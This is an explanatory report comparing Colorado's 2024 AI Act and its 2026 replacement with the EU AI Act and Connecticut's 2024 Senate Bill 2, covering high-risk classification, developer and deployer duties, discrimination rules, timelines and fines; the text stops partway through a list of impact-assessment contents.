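# Colorado's March 2026 AI proposal and the EU's risk-based model

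## Risk-based AI law and the events in Colorado

On 17 March 2026, a working group convened by Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, proposed replacing the state's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. That law, Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act), was the first in any US state to regulate AI across many kinds of important decisions at once. It required companies to look for and reduce the risk of discrimination in their systems. The March proposal removed most of these duties. It gave people notice that a system would help decide their case, a chance to correct wrong data, and human review. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, described the proposal as a rollback of "many of the law's strict requirements" and a shift toward transparency. Legislators enacted a version of it in May 2026 as Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act), which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

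### What makes a law risk-based

A risk-based law sorts AI systems by how much harm their use could do and sets heavier duties for the riskier groups. If the same model suggests recipes in one product and ranks loan applicants in another, the law regulates the ranking and mostly leaves the recipes alone. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, whose tiers run from banned practices down to systems with no special duties. Colorado's 2024 Act had a simpler structure, but as the law firm Mayer Brown noted in *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026), both laws place their main obligations on systems they class as "high risk".

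The 2026 Act no longer uses that label, and IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, wrote in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* that the Act replaces a risk-based framework with disclosure. That description fits the Act's duties, but it fits less clearly with which systems the Act covers, because that still depends on what is at stake in the decisions they are used to make. For example, the Act imposes duties on a company that uses software to screen tenants but not on one that uses software to schedule meetings.

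### Duties before use and duties to affected people

Most of the disagreement over Colorado's law concerns two kinds of duty. The first is to assess, test and document a system, and reduce any risks found, before a company uses it on anyone. The second is to notify the person whose case the system helped decide, explain the result, correct the data and reconsider the decision.

The 2024 Act imposed both kinds of duty, and *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, lists examples of each. The first kind includes the risk-management program, the impact assessment (a written study of a system's purpose, data, discrimination risks and safeguards) and the developer's duty to share information about a system's purpose, training and known risks. The second includes notices and explanations to consumers. The paper also lists a duty to report algorithmic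 discrimination to the state Attorney General, which fits neither kind very well, since the company owed it to the state.

Assessing a system and informing applicants catch different mistakes. If a landlord buys a tenant-screening score that counts an eviction of someone else with the same name, an assessment of the whole system could easily miss that one record. An applicant who was told that the score counted against them and shown the data behind it would spot the error at once. A score might instead use accurate records but mark down a whole group of applicants for no good reason. No single applicant can see this, because each sees only one result. Testing and assessment are meant to find such problems by comparing results across hundreds of people. Rights of correction help little here, and the signed text of the 2026 Act limits them further. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill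 26-189* lets a person demand correction of inaccurate personal data, but not of "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".

The two kinds of duty cannot be told apart by timing alone. The 2026 Act requires a company to give notice before it uses a system in a decision, but this is still a duty to the affected person, because the company can post the notice without examining the system.

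The 2026 Act kept some of the earlier law's duties. A developer must still describe a system's intended uses, the categories of its training data, its known limitations, and how to use and monitor it. According to IAPP, the Act removed the duty of care and the requirements for risk-management programs and impact assessments.

### Who owes the duties, and for which decisions

A developer, which the EU's law calls a "provider", makes or sells the system. A deployer, such as an employer, lender or landlord, uses it on people. In the example above, the tenant-screening company is the developer and the landlord is the deployer. The difference matters because usually only the developer knows how the score works and only the landlord knows what happened to the applicant.

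Under the 2026 Act, a consequential decision is one about a person's access to, or the terms of, education, employment, housing, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. The Act leaves out advertising, search and content moderation, among other things. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) pointed out in *A view from DC* that the Act applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits.

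Both the March proposal and the 2026 Act use the term "automated decision-making technology", or ADMT, instead of the 2024 Act's "AI systems". ADMT is technology that computes an output from personal data to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. It becomes "covered" ADMT, and subject to the new duties, when a company uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision. This roughly means that the output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the result.

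Algorithmic discrimination, the harm at the center of the 2024 Act, means unlawful different treatment of a protected group, or an unlawful unequal effect on one, that results from using an AI system. The first is intentional discrimination, as when a lender turns women down because they are women. The second is disparate impact, in which a neutral rule has an unequal effect. For example, if a lender requires five years of unbroken employment, 70 of 100 male applicants might meet the rule but only 45 of 100 female applicants, because more of the women took time out to raise children. The rule then has a disparate impact even though nobody at the lender meant to disfavor women. Whether that impact is unlawful usually depends on how good the lender's reason is and whether a rule with a less unequal effect would serve as well.

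Disparate impact is the harder problem for AI. A model can produce the lender's pattern without receiving an applicant's sex as an input, because employment gaps, first names or shopping habits can act as proxies for it. The developer may not know this is happening, and finding out requires comparing the model's results across groups. If the law requires that comparison, it does so before the model is used.

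The constitutional fight began in April 2026, when Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 Act. The US government joined the suit on xAI's side. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the government argued that a company liable for disparities will adjust its system by race or sex until they disappear, and that this is itself discrimination. Defenders of such laws would answer that a company can look for a disparity and fix the faulty rule behind it without setting quotas. The 2026 Act avoids part of this dispute because it imposes no duty of its own to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It leaves existing anti-discrimination law in force and provides that using an ADMT is no defense under that law.

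### The word "comprehensive"

Journalists and lawyers regularly called the 2024 Act the first "comprehensive" state AI law, but the word has never meant a law about all AI. The public radio station KUNC used the term in *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026), then added that the law was not aimed at deepfakes or fraud. Colorado passed a separate law on chatbots in its 2026 session.

People who call an AI law comprehensive seem to mean a mixture of breadth and depth. A broad statute covers many sectors and both developers and deployers, while a narrower one might cover only hiring tools or only insurers. Depth is how much the statute requires them to do. The law firm ZwillGen meant both when it called the 2024 Act a model of "comprehensive risk-based regulation" in *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026). But Mayer Brown, which had called the 2024 Act the most comprehensive AI law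 in the country, also called its replacement comprehensive in May, in *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026). That is defensible if the word refers only to breadth. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) described the new regime as lighter-touch but said that it "retains broad applicability". The claim that Colorado gave up on comprehensive AI law is therefore about depth.

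### Timeline

- 17 May 2024: Colorado enacts the 2024 Act, with a start date of 1 February 2026.
- August 2025: Legislators meet in special session, fail to agree on a substantive fix, and move the start date to 30 June 2026. The law firm Reed Smith counted four competing proposals.
- October 2025: Polis assembles the working group. It meets behind closed doors, often with business and technology groups on one side and civil-rights and labor groups on the other, as The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reported.
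- 17 March 2026: The group releases its draft bill, and Polis announces that its members support it unanimously.
- 9 April 2026: xAI sues Colorado's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, in federal court. The US government joins the suit on 24 April.
- 27 April 2026: The court approves an agreement between the parties that suspends enforcement.
- 14 May 2026: Polis signs the 2026 Act.
- 11 August 2026: The Attorney General opens public comment on draft rules.
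- 6 October 2026: The Attorney General's office issues a revised draft, and holds a public hearing on 26 October.
- 1 January 2027: The 2026 Act takes effect.

The 2026 Act repeals and replaces the 2024 Act only on 1 January 2027, six months after the older law's start date of 30 June 2026. Read literally, the 2024 Act's duties were in effect for those six months, but the April agreement kept them from being enforced. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the Attorney General from opening an investigation into violations during the period it covers. Lawyers commonly write that the 2024 Act never took effect, which is fair in practice.

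The order also protects companies from enforcement of any replacement law from the 2026 session until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction (an order that would block enforcement while the case goes on). xAI has until 28 days after the Attorney General adopts final rules to make that request, and the court docket showed no such filing by mid-November. Companies will owe the new duties from 1 January 2027, but this protection may well still apply then, so the Attorney General may be unable to act on a breach for some time.

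### From draft bill to binding rules

The working group's draft had no legal force. In Colorado, as in most US states, a member of the legislature has to introduce a bill, and both chambers have to pass it in identical form before the governor can sign it. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced the bill on 1 May. Two Senate committees amended it, the full Senate amended it again at second reading, and the Senate passed it at third reading on 7 May by 34 votes to 1. The House took it up that same day, amended it in committee, and passed it on 9 May by 57 to 6. The Senate agreed to the House's changes on 12 May. The governor had 30 days to sign or veto the bills left at the end of the session, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), and signed this one on 14 May.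 The formal process took only two weeks after two years of argument, which suggests that the main bargaining had happened outside it.

The Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer, is the only official who can enforce the statute. By 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must adopt rules on what companies tell people after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal, and on how correction and human review work. The Attorney General may also adopt other rules, including ones that clarify "materially influence". Before adopting any rules, the office must publish a draft, take written comments and hold at least one hearing. The rules bind companies, but they can only fill in what the statute's wording leaves open.

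The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), which the Attorney General's office issued in August, proposed two readings of a "de minimis" factor, meaning one too small to bring a system under the Act. Under the first, only a trifling or incidental factor is de minimis. Under the second, any factor that is not "substantial" is de minimis, which is close to the test in the 2024 Act. A loan officer might read an applicant's whole file, glance at a computed score that points the same way, and approve a smaller loan than the applicant wanted. The first reading would probably cover that decision, but the second might well not if the officer relied mainly on the file and had the authority and knowledge to decide without the score.

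In the same notice, the department asked whether its rules should require developers to report any tests they ran, with the results, or to state that they ran none. The 2026 Act makes developers disclose known risks, so a developer that never tested its product may have very little to disclose. Requiring these reports would let a landlord or lender choosing between two products see which developer had tested its product, though it would not restore the impact assessment.

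## The EU AI Act

The idea of heavier duties for "high-risk" AI systems came to Colorado from the European Union. The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024. It applies in stages, and its high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Act binds companies directly in all 27 member states, including foreign companies that sell AI systems there. Smuha noted in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that other governments had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time.

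### The tiers

The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, as European Parliament Research explained in *AI Act* (2025). *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, lists four risk levels for systems: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

Article 5 bans the practices in the highest risk tier. A company may not manipulate people with deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, or exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. It may not build face-recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet, infer someone's race or religion from biometric data, or read the emotions of workers and students except for medical or safety reasons. The article also bans social scoring, predictions of crime based only on a person's profile, and (with exceptions) live facial recognition by police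 in public places. Few of these bans affect ordinary decisions about jobs and loans, though an employer could not use software meant to read a candidate's emotions in a video interview. The original bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. By early 2026 no authority had announced enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

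At the limited-risk level, Article 50 requires disclosure. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know that they are talking to a machine. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. A deployer must label deepfakes, and must tell people when it uses a system to read their emotions or sort them by biometric data. The levels can overlap, so the provider of a chatbot that interviews job applicants has both these duties and the high-risk ones.

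Everything else, such as a spam filter or the opponents in a video game, is minimal-risk. WilmerHale wrote that this level triggers no obligations, which is nearly right. Article 4 originally required every provider and deployer, whatever the risk, to make sure that staff understood AI well enough to work with it. After the Omnibus, they only have to take measures that support this "AI literacy".

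The Act covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, in a separate chapter because their developers cannot foresee every way customers will use them. The developer must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. If a software company builds a loan-scoring product on another company's language model, the model's developer must meet the duties for general-purpose models, and the software company must meet those for high-risk systems.

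### How a system becomes high-risk

The provider classifies the system before selling it. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the provider first checks whether the product is an AI system and what its intended purpose is. A spreadsheet that adds up points under rules a person wrote is probably not an AI system, even if a bank uses it to refuse loans. The intended purpose is the one the provider specifies. Mondaq reported that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not change the classification. A tool that ranks job applicants is still high-risk even if a recruiter reads every file.

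The official text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two routes into the high-risk tier. Under the first, which is based on product-safety law, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside safety assessment before sale. Such products include some medical devices and lifts.

An AI system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, the route that matters for comparison with Colorado. The annex, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Employment uses include filtering applications, evaluating candidates and helping decide promotions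 and dismissals. Essential-service uses include credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and assessing eligibility for public benefits. The annex has no entry for private rentals, so a tenant-screening score would probably be high-risk only if it amounted to a credit score.

Article 6(3) makes an exception for some systems on this list. A system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", wording close to the test in Colorado's 2026 Act. A provider cannot rely on that general phrase alone. It must also intend the system for at least one of four tasks:

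- a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data (an example from the law firm Freshfields)
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the wording of a letter
- detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as one essay that a teacher graded unusually harshly, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
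- preparing for an assessment, for instance by translating an applicant's documents

The exception never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, reliability or finances. This excludes most scoring and ranking tools in hiring and lending. A résumé parser that copies job titles into a table may qualify, but one that also scores candidates almost certainly does not.

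Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exception. A provider that uses it must write down its reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database, and give the reasoning to national authorities on request. No authority approves the decision in advance, so a provider could sell a wrongly exempted system until a regulator noticed, and the database entry would be one of the few clues. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples of systems that do and do not qualify, but its guidance pages still refer to a draft.

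### What a provider must do before sale

A provider of a high-risk system must first set up risk management. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, in *High-risk AI systems*, describes this as a continuous process over the system's whole life. The provider identifies the harms that normal use and foreseeable misuse could cause, reduces them, and tests the system against metrics it set beforehand.

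Data governance requires the data used to train and test the system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. A provider that did this properly would have a good chance of catching the employment-gap problem in the earlier lending example. Testing for racial bias is harder because it usually requires data on race, which EU data-protection law restricts. The Act therefore lets providers use such data to find and correct bias, provided that synthetic or anonymized data would not be adequate and that they delete the data on race afterwards.

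Under the final text published by the Council of the EU, the provider must write technical documentation before sale and keep it for ten years. The system must log events automatically, and the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Human oversight must partly be built into the system, so that a person can understand the output, override it and stop the system. The Act also requires adequate accuracy and security, instructions for deployers, and a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reports.

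Conformity assessment is the formal check that the system meets these requirements. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider does this check itself. An independent assessor, called a notified body, is involved for some biometric systems and for many products that already need outside assessment. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, and registers the system in the EU database. A hiring tool can therefore reach the market on the provider's own paperwork, without any official having examined it, though it may be inspected later.

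After the sale, the provider must monitor the system, report serious incidents, and correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants may have taken on all of a provider's duties.

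### What the deployer owes, and to whom

Deployers have fewer duties than providers. Under Article 26, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must also tell those people that the system is being used.

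Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a system. The assessment describes how and how often they will use the system, which groups it could affect and how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It does not apply to ordinary private employers, even though hiring is on the high-risk list.

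Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain decisions about them and of the main elements of those decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system (other than one for critical infrastructure), and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article gives no right to correct data or to have a human reconsider the case. In the EU, those rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since 2018. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right, and according to a contribution published by the research group AlgoSoc, it may have limited practical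 effect alongside the GDPR. It could still help when a person makes the final decision using a system's score, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions mostly cover cases with no real human involvement.

### Fines

The ceiling for a fine is usually a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, which reproduces the consolidated text, gives these ceilings:

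- €35 million or 7% for banned practices
- €15 million or 3% for most other duties, including those of high-risk providers and deployers, and for general-purpose models
- €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information to authorities

A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million for breaking the high-risk rules. Fines for small and medium-sized companies are capped at the lower figure, so one with a turnover of €20 million would pay at most €600,000.

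The duties listed in the €15 million penalty tier do not include the fundamental rights impact assessment or the right to an explanation, so penalties for breaching those depend largely on national law. Affected people can complain to the national authority that supervises the market, but the Act itself gives them no right to sue for damages.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The European Parliament adopted an amended version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amended version entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have started.

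| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Two new bans | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
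| High-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Most of the simplifications help smaller companies or remove duplicate work. Small and medium-sized companies, and those that have just outgrown that category, may use a shorter form for technical documentation. A deployer can reuse parts of its data-protection assessment in its fundamental rights assessment. Providers that rely on Article 6(3) must still register, but with fewer details. The Omnibus also took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

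The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. The bans can cover a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, may now process sensitive data to look for bias, but this part of the law does not require them to look for it. The AI Office, part of the Commission, gained sole responsibility for supervising many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

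### A high-risk regime that nobody has had to follow

As of December 2026, no provider or deployer has had to comply with the high-risk duties. Member states have had to designate authorities and notified bodies, and some companies have prepared voluntarily, but there is no record of enforcement. Nobody yet knows from experience what the assessments cost or how many biased systems they catch. Article 86 also has little effect so far. It is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

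A grace period will delay the high-risk duties for some systems. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling the same design without meeting those duties until it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private employer could keep using an older hiring tool indefinitely. Many AI products change often enough to lose this protection, though companies and regulators may well disagree about what counts as a significant change.

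The European Parliament and Council justified the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and argued that keeping the old dates risked a significant rise in costs. The Act's requirements are general. It calls for "sufficiently representative" data, for example, but sets no number. European standards bodies are writing the detail, and a provider that follows an officially recognized standard is legally presumed to comply. Without those standards, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant and perhaps redo the work a year later. Banks welcomed the extra time, as Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, although the duty to disclose chatbots still applied from August.

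This is a good argument about cost, but it does not show that compliance was impossible. The standards are voluntary, and a provider could have documented its system, tested it for bias and assigned human oversight without them. For 16 more months, people who apply for jobs and loans will face systems that nobody had to assess under the Act, because of delays they did not cause. The grace period also gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline. A shorter delay, or one limited to the requirements that most depend on standards, would have addressed part of the official concern with less harm to those people.

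Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objected from the opposite side that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they delayed the demands without fixing the problem. The objection is fair for Annex III systems, whose main duties will be almost the same in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must have the supporting measures ready in time, but the new dates do not depend on them. If the standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for another delay.

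## Connecticut's 2024 bill and the Colorado AI Act of 2024

The idea of a "high-risk" AI system reached Colorado largely through Connecticut. In 2023 James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, began bringing together lawmakers from other states to study AI and compare draft bills. The group grew to include members of both parties from dozens of states, and the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, helped run it. Its members hoped that state AI laws would at least share definitions, so that companies would not face different rules in each state. Maroney proposed Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 in 2024, which FPF's *Setting the Stage* described as a leading framework for state AI law. Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of the Colorado Senate and a member of the group, introduced a closely related bill in Colorado in April 2024.

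### Connecticut's Senate Bill 2

*Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (Rice, 2024) summarizes the version that Connecticut's senators voted on. Companies that developed or used AI for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Companies that used these systems would also have had to run a risk-management program, complete yearly impact assessments and notify people before using a system on them. Someone who was refused could have demanded an explanation, corrected wrong data and, where technically feasible, appealed to a human. Chatbots would have had to be identified as such, and developers would have had to mark AI-generated content. The bill also covered political deepfakes, sexual images made without consent, and job training.

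The state Senate passed the bill by 24 votes to 12 on 24 April 2024, with Democrats in favor and Republicans against, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024). The Democrats passed it over the objections of their own governor, Ned Lamont. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that a compromise had failed two days earlier, and that Lamont thought the bill was premature, could harm the state's economy, and was better left to the federal government or a group of states. Maroney could have cited the multistate group in response to the last objection, but agreement among lawmakers on wording does not commit their states to pass anything, and the first state to act would still have done so alone.

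Lamont threatened a veto, and the House never voted on the bill. Plural Policy's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the bill's last action as its placement on the House calendar on 25 April. Connecticut's session closed on 8 May, the day Colorado's House passed Rodriguez's bill.

### What Colorado copied and what it changed

Rodriguez's original bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*, follows almost line by line an earlier committee version of Maroney's bill, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Both require reasonable care against "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". Both list the same seven items for an impact assessment, make deployers keep the records for three years, and give companies 90 days to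 report discrimination they discover. They also share examples, such as the "model cards" (short documents on a model's uses, performance and limits) that developers would give to deployers.

The two bills then changed in similar ways. On 19 April, *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024), from Connecticut's main business lobby, CBIA, still described the state's bill as covering AI that was a "controlling factor" in a decision. The text that passed five days later used "substantial factor", meaning a factor that assists in a decision and can alter its outcome. An amendment for Colorado's Senate Judiciary Committee (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) uses nearly the same words, so the sponsors were probably still sharing drafts.

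| | Connecticut, committee version | Colorado, as introduced | Connecticut, as passed by the Senate | Colorado, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much the AI must matter | "Controlling factor" | "Key factor" | Assists in the decision and could alter it | Assists in the decision and could alter it |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | No, but a working group to study them | No |
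| Marking of AI-generated content | Yes | Yes, except text | Yes | No |
| Correction and appeal | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exemption for small deployers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 60-day cure period | Until 30 June 2026 | Until 30 June 2026 | Until 30 June 2026 | None |
| Start of the main duties | 1 July 2025 | 1 July 2025 | 1 February 2026 | 1 February 2026 |

Colorado's legislators made most of their changes to the bill within a week. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), a late version, records Senate amendments on 2 and 3 May and House amendments on 7 and 8 May. Governor Polis signed the bill on 17 May, with reservations.

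Many of the changes helped companies. Legislators removed criminal justice and "essential goods" from the list of covered decisions and took enforcement power away from district attorneys. They limited the developer's duty of care to risks from "intended and contracted uses". Deployers had to include information in an impact assessment only if it was reasonably known or available to them. The first draft required deployers to describe how they had eliminated risks, but the amended version required them to describe how they had mitigated them.

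Two other changes made the bill stricter. Colorado dropped the cure period, in which a company could fix a violation before the Attorney General sued. It also widened the definition of a high-risk system. The original bill covered only systems "specifically developed and marketed", or substantially modified, for important decisions. A landlord who pasted rental applications into a general chatbot and asked it to pick a tenant might not have been covered. Under the final text, coverage depended on how the deployer used the system, so the landlord would have been covered.

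### Which systems and decisions the 2024 Act covered

The enacted text, the Colorado General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs", such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. Software that rejects every applicant below an income that a manager typed in probably falls outside this definition, because it doesn't infer how to generate its outputs.

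An AI system was high-risk if, when deployed, it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. The decision had to have a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident received one of these eight things, or on its cost or terms:

- education enrollment or an education opportunity
- employment or an employment opportunity
- a financial or lending service
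- an essential government service
- health-care services
- housing
- insurance
- a legal service

The Act used the word "consumer" for anyone affected, including job applicants and patients.

A substantial factor had to come from an AI system, assist in making the decision, and be capable of altering the outcome. This test was fairly easy to meet, despite the word "substantial". The Attorney General would have had to prove only that the output could have changed the result in a particular case, not that it did. The definition also included any content or recommendation about a person that served as "a basis" for the decision. If a university's admissions staff had relied partly on a language model's summaries of applicants' essays, the university would probably have been using a high-risk system, even if no software had ranked the applicants.

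Like the EU AI Act, the 2024 Act excluded systems intended for a narrow procedural task or, under similar conditions, for detecting patterns in past decisions. It also listed 18 technologies that were not high-risk, among them calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters, video games and chatbots with a suitable use policy. But the list did not apply when the technology made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. Only systems that did so were high-risk in the first place, so the list changed almost nothing. It probably served mainly to reassure companies that sold such products.

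### Algorithmic discrimination and reasonable care

The Colorado General Assembly defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that comes from using an AI system and puts people at a disadvantage because of a protected characteristic. The definition covered age, color, disability, ethnicity, genetic information, limited proficiency in English, national origin, race, religion, reproductive health, sex, veteran status and any other classification that state or federal law protects.

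There were exceptions for private clubs, for companies that used a system only to test for or prevent discrimination, and for those that used one only to widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Without the testing exception, a lender checking its model for bias on sample applications might have worried that the test itself was a violation.

Colorado's definition used the word "unlawful", while Connecticut's committee version had used "unjustified", which could include a disparity that no existing law forbids. Colorado's wording seems to refer to ordinary anti-discrimination law, so the Act mostly required companies to guard against things that were already illegal. Some of its coverage was unclear. For example, the Act named limited proficiency in English, which is not usually a protected characteristic of its own in US law, though courts sometimes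 treat language rules as discrimination by national origin. The Act did not explain whether naming it created new protection.

Developers and deployers of high-risk systems both had to "use reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Under this standard, which is familiar in US law, a company must do what a sensible company would do in the circumstances, but it need not achieve perfect results. A lender that had tested its model properly and found no disparity would not have broken this duty just because one appeared later. It would still have had to report the problem, and might have been liable under other laws.

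Because "reasonable care" is vague, the Act added a rebuttable presumption. If the Attorney General sued a company that had taken every step required by the Act and the Attorney General's rules, the court would assume at first that the company had used reasonable care. The Attorney General could still win with evidence to the contrary, for instance that a landlord had filed an impact assessment but ignored repeated complaints from Black applicants.

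The enacted text made each step a separate duty, and skipping one was a violation even if nobody suffered discrimination. The official summary of the original bill had given the impression that companies could choose whether to take the steps in return for the legal protection of the presumption. The presumption also had no effect on lawsuits under other laws, so a rejected applicant suing under a civil-rights statute would not have had to overcome it.

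### What developers had to do

A developer had to give deployers documentation that covered:

- the system's purpose, intended benefits, foreseeable uses and known harmful uses
- the types of data used to train it, in summary
- its known or foreseeable limitations, including risks of discrimination
- how the developer had evaluated it for performance and for mitigation of discrimination before offering it
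- how the developer had checked the data for suitability and bias
- what the developer had done to reduce foreseeable risks
- how people should use it, not use it, and monitor it

The developer also had to give deployers, as far as feasible, whatever they needed to complete an impact assessment. A company that built a system only for its own use did not have to write this documentation.

The public would have received much less information. A developer had to publish a summary, on its website or in a public inventory, of the types of high-risk systems it offered and how it managed their discrimination risks. It had to keep the summary accurate and update it within 90 days of a deliberate change that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination.

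If a developer's own testing showed that a system in use had caused or probably caused discrimination, the developer had 90 days to disclose the risk to the Attorney General and to every deployer it knew of. The same deadline applied after a credible report from a deployer. This could have been one of the Act's most useful provisions, because a landlord who noticed that a screening score was wrongly rejecting disabled tenants might have told only the vendor, which would then have had to warn its other customers.

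The Attorney General could also demand a developer's documentation without first showing that it was relevant to an investigation, which the original bill had required. Developers did not have to disclose trade secrets to deployers or the public.

The Act required developers to describe their evaluations but set no test, metric or pass mark. A developer would almost certainly have had to test for bias to meet the duty of care. But one developer could have compared results for every protected group and another only for men and women, and each could have argued that its approach was reasonable. The Attorney General had the power to write more specific rules.

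### What deployers had to do

A deployer had to run a risk-management program with written policies, processes and named personnel for finding, documenting and reducing discrimination risks. The program had to be reasonable given the deployer's size, the system's uses, and the amount and sensitivity of the data. It also had to take account of a recognized framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in organizations.

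The deployer also had to complete an impact assessment for each high-risk system, or for a group of comparable ones, and repeat it every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. HR Dive, a trade publication for personnel managers, reported that employers would have to assess "all AI systems", but the duty covered only high-risk ones. The assessment had to describe:

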